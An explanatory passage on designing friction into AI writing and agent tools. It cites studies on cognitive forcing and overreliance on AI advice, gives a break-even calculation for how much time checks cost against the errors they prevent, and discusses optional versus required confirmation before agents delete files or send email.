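Users don't always prefer the designs that make them less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Chen and Gero and by Zheng and colleagues, cognitive forcing (making people think about a decision instead of simply accepting an AI's advice) reduced overreliance, but people rated it less favourably. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, clickable questions made people more satisfied, but they also accepted more errors. A company that chose between these designs by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leads users to accept more errors.

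Hu and colleagues' panel may avoid this conflict. People preferred it on all six ratings, and in simulation it was about as accurate as typed questions. But if clicking makes people feel that a matter is settled, as Zheng and colleagues suspect, the panel could have the same side effect.

Friction also has to save more time than it takes. Think Multiplier added 3.4 minutes to each text. If a check took that long, and a mistake such as the wrong dinner date took eight minutes to fix, the check would have to prevent a mistake in 43% of tasks to break even. If the mistake took 800 minutes to fix, preventing one mistake in about every 235 tasks would be enough.

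The right amount of friction also depends on what the user is doing. One of Chen and Gero's participants wanted the model to ask questions while they developed an argument but to give examples when asked, and found more questions frustrating once the argument was settled. Chen and Gero suggest letting users turn friction on and off, and point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, launched in July 2025, as a sign that some people want friction. An optional check won't protect users who don't realise the model has misunderstood them, so a product should require a check before an agent deletes files or sends an email.
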